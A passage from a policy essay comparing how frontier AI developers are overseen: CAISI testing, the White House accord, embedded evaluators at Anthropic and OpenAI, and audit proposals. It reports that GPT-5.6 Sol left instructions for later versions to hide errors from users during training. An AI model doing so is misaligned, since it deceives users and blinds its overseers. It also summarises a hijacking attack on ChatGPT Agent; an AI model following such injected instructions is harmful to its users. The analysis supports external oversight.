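Federal oversight in the US depends mostly on the companies' consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, evaluates OpenAI's models under a voluntary agreement. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI staff examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites on a user's behalf. They found two new security flaws, and at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which tricks an agent into following an outsider's instructions, and succeeded about half the time. This is OpenAI's own account, but a company has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its product.

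This is the clearest American case of a government narrowing the expertise gap in AI. CAISI's testers needed early access and knowledge of computer security, and they learned more about how such agents fail. They can do this testing only as long as companies allow it.

President Trump's order of June 2026 also provides for developers to voluntarily give the government access to frontier models before release. In September, a group of organisations asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing these models, so that Congress could see it while working on its own rules (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the framework, outsiders can't tell what a model has to do to pass.

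On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. The companies are Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promises four layers of control:

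1. It monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training as well as in use, and ensures that they don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Because the first layer covers training, the accord reaches models that a company never sells. In that respect it is broader than the EU's rules, though it is weaker in almost every other way. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither creates a government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. The companies will work out standards among themselves. The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

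On 3 December officials met the companies and announced deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes from a White House statement. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls, which the auditors are supposed to check against, are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same day.

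Companies also hire their own financial auditors, formally through their boards or shareholders, but outsiders write the accounting rules, and in the US a public body inspects the auditors of listed companies. The accord has neither safeguard, so it keeps the two features that failed in Gujarat, where plants chose their auditors and nobody checked the auditors' work.

| Arrangement | Sets the standard | Tests | Judges | Publication |
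|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Legislators, with experts who drafted the code | Developer, usually with outside evaluators if it signed the code | Developer first; the Commission can overrule it | Developer publishes summaries where needed |
| California's SB 53 | Developer, in its own framework | Developer | Developer; the attorney general can sue | Developer publishes its framework and a report on each new model |
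| CAISI's voluntary tests | CAISI chooses the tests | CAISI | Developer decides what to change | OpenAI published an account of the 2025 tests |
| White House Accord | The companies together | Developer and an auditor it hires | A committee of the developer's board | Auditor reports to the board committee |

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has gone further than other AI developers in giving outsiders access. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to its internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it lets evaluators see that material and report their conclusions. The company says it wants to "close the gap between what evaluators understand" about its systems and what it understands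 itself.

A few months earlier, METR had worked on much tighter terms. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its report before publication. The October terms also took some negotiation. Reuters reported, in a story NDTV carried as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on.

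On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, after Anthropic made a similar commitment. Apollo's terms are the most detailed, and the table compares them with METR's at Anthropic. The table draws on NDTV, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and Mowshowitz's (2026) blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements at length.

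| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about whether models secretly work against their developer, for agreed models and periods |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Relevant code, data, training records and saved versions of models |
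| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds because sharing is infeasible, risks security or exposes intellectual property |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to treat the team like colleagues | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest names |
| Publication | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand | Apollo reaches its own conclusions; OpenAI can have confidential evidence removed |
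| Disputes | METR can say publicly that a redaction goes too far | Apollo can explain how redactions weaken its conclusions |

Both agreements bar the company from suppressing a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but they also protect real secrets. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture partly because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it.

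The larger difference is who decides what the evaluators look at. METR can follow a problem through most of Anthropic's systems. Apollo examines four claims that it and OpenAI agreed beforehand, for example that training did not reward subversion. These claims are sensible to test, since OpenAI had itself reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for later versions to hide errors from users. But an evaluator who checks agreed claims will struggle to find a problem that, like MCAS, nobody thought to make a claim about.

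OpenAI's other three agreements are narrower or vaguer:

- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access, and sees samples of saved versions, training runs and monitoring records. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed in October. The two also plan a test of OpenAI's monitoring.
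- **Transluce** can use only the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).
- **Goodfire** will study the models' internal workings, chiefly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

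Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological part of the company's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It is in the lowest of three tiers, and Anthropic says it may move SecureBio up after the review.

### Conversations with staff

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. By her reading, only two of the four groups at OpenAI can really talk to staff, and none can read Slack, where employees discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's copy of the NPR story, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

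Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it, even in an approved conversation, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring tool was switched off for a week. Apollo would have to find the records, which OpenAI might withhold on security grounds, or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers might not learn that the monitor had been off.

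The rule has some justification, since an employee can be wrong or repeat gossip, and printing an unchecked remark would be unfair to the company. Having to tell OpenAI who has come forward is harder to defend. JATR thought similar limits on contact with the FAA had discouraged Boeing's representatives from raising concerns. METR proposed private staff interviews in October for much the same reason.

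OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't on the list. Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of groups and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's promise. That seems right, because "employee-like access" would normally include reading the company's messages and choosing whom to ask.

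OpenAI had also fired three employees who worked on safety. They said afterwards that they feared the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion. After the November announcement he called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly. Korbak knows from his former role what evaluators need, but he also has a grievance because he was fired. The timing and the employees' worries don't show that OpenAI fired them for defending the evaluators, but evaluators did lose someone inside the company who knew how to help them.

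SB 53 protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the public or a breach of the act. It may not protect someone who complains that the company is breaking a voluntary promise, which is a gap if evaluators rely mostly on such promises.

### Can six people audit a laboratory?

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Evaluators with an employee's access also get an employee's volume of documents, and he expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up. In his experience of security audits, two auditors find real faults in the areas they reach, while the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

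The numbers support him if auditing means reading everything. Six people working for four months put in two person-years. Reading the Hugging Face transcripts alone could take one person 30 years, so a team like Apollo's would get through roughly a fifteenth of them. But the three Hugging Face investigators learned a good deal in only six days, and Apollo's team will have nearly thirty times as many person-days.

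Other regulators, such as the NRC with its small teams of resident inspectors, don't check everything either. The six METR employees need to pick the right questions and get honest answers, and access to staff makes that much more likely. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests would also allow the kind of second reading that worked in Gujarat.

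Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom bank supervisors place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Krell points out that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of examined practice. More importantly, bank examiners work for the state. A bank can't send them away, and their agency can make it hold more capital. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, though it can publish, and it can complain in public if Anthropic redacts too much.

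Its funding is unusual too. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for this work, though companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and free use of their models. Taking no payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on invitations, and Wijk and colleagues admitted that concern about this had influenced some of their editorial choices. A legal right of access would address this dependence better than a fee would.

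### Proposals for auditors and an industry body

In their January 2026 paper on auditing, Brundage and colleagues want outside audits of frontier developers to become routine. They recommend the lowest of their four levels of confidence as a baseline for all frontier developers, and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

Two Californian bills dealt with who the auditors would be. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers, giving those certified some protection against lawsuits. This resembles the EU's system of notified bodies, but with a bigger reward for the manufacturer. A developer that could choose its certifier and gain legal protection from the certificate would have a strong reason to look for a lenient one. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.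 It addressed the fourth task of oversight, checking the checker, which the White House Accord leaves out.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American brokers have to join and fund through fees. FINRA writes rules and examines and punishes firms, but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. An industry body could hire engineers at industry salaries and pool what it learned from several developers, which no single company can do. But FINRA oversees thousands of firms and can risk offending any of them, while an AI body that relied on half a dozen developers would find that much harder. Hassabis's version would also lack a check like the SEC's unless a public agency supervised it.

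Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls for legislation with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November 2026: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. He says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. He also describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practice pressures others to copy it.

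The evaluator agreements are a test of Amodei's theory. As it predicts, Altman copied Anthropic's promise in September, but OpenAI's terms in November were much narrower. One case proves little, but it suggests that competitors may copy an announcement more readily than the demanding details behind it. That is a reason to write the details into law, as Amodei now recommends.

A company that asks for regulation of its own industry invites suspicion. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear, and of harming start-ups. He had a point about costs, since six evaluators and the staff to answer their questions are a small expense for Anthropic but a large one for a new company. Thresholds like the $500 million in SB 53 remove most of that burden from small firms, but they do less for a company just above the line.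 Limits on the speed of AI development could also protect whichever companies are ahead when the limits start. These concerns don't show that the rules are bad, but they are a good reason for people without a stake in the leading companies to write them.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has criticised plans for audits without enforcement. The Gujarat trial supports this objection, since honest reports probably reduced pollution only because the regulator punished the worst offenders. Under the accord, an auditor's bad report goes to the company's own board, whereas in the EU it could lead to a fine or the model's withdrawal.

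Lilian Edwards, a scholar of technology law, warns of cultural capture, in which overseers come to share the outlook of the people they oversee. Embedded evaluators are especially exposed to it because they sit in the developer's offices, often have similar training to its staff, and may want a job there. But they need to be close to the staff to understand the systems, as Downer argued about aircraft. They could rotate between developers, as the NRC's inspectors do between plants, if the companies trusted them with one another's secrets.

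### Where the knowledge ends up

METR isn't a regulator, so what it learns doesn't by itself narrow the expertise gap. Outsiders probably learn more about how a frontier developer works from Anthropic's agreement than from any other, but most of that knowledge stays with a team of six. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. The government, like the public, learns what METR publishes after redactions. The embedded agreements help the state manage the gap by placing trusted people where they can learn what it doesn't know. The accord does the same with less access.

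AISI and CAISI narrow the expertise gap because their testers work for the government and apply what they learn from one model to the next. However, neither body can make a company cooperate. The European Commission has a legal right of access to models, but it has had its full powers only since August 2026 and has much less practice than AISI at testing frontier models.

These strengths could be combined at fairly low cost. A legislature could require embedded evaluators to brief a government institute in confidence, or let the institute place its own staff on the teams. The European Commission could do something similar under its existing powers by appointing independent experts who have already worked inside a developer. They would bring that experience and would no longer need the developer's invitation.
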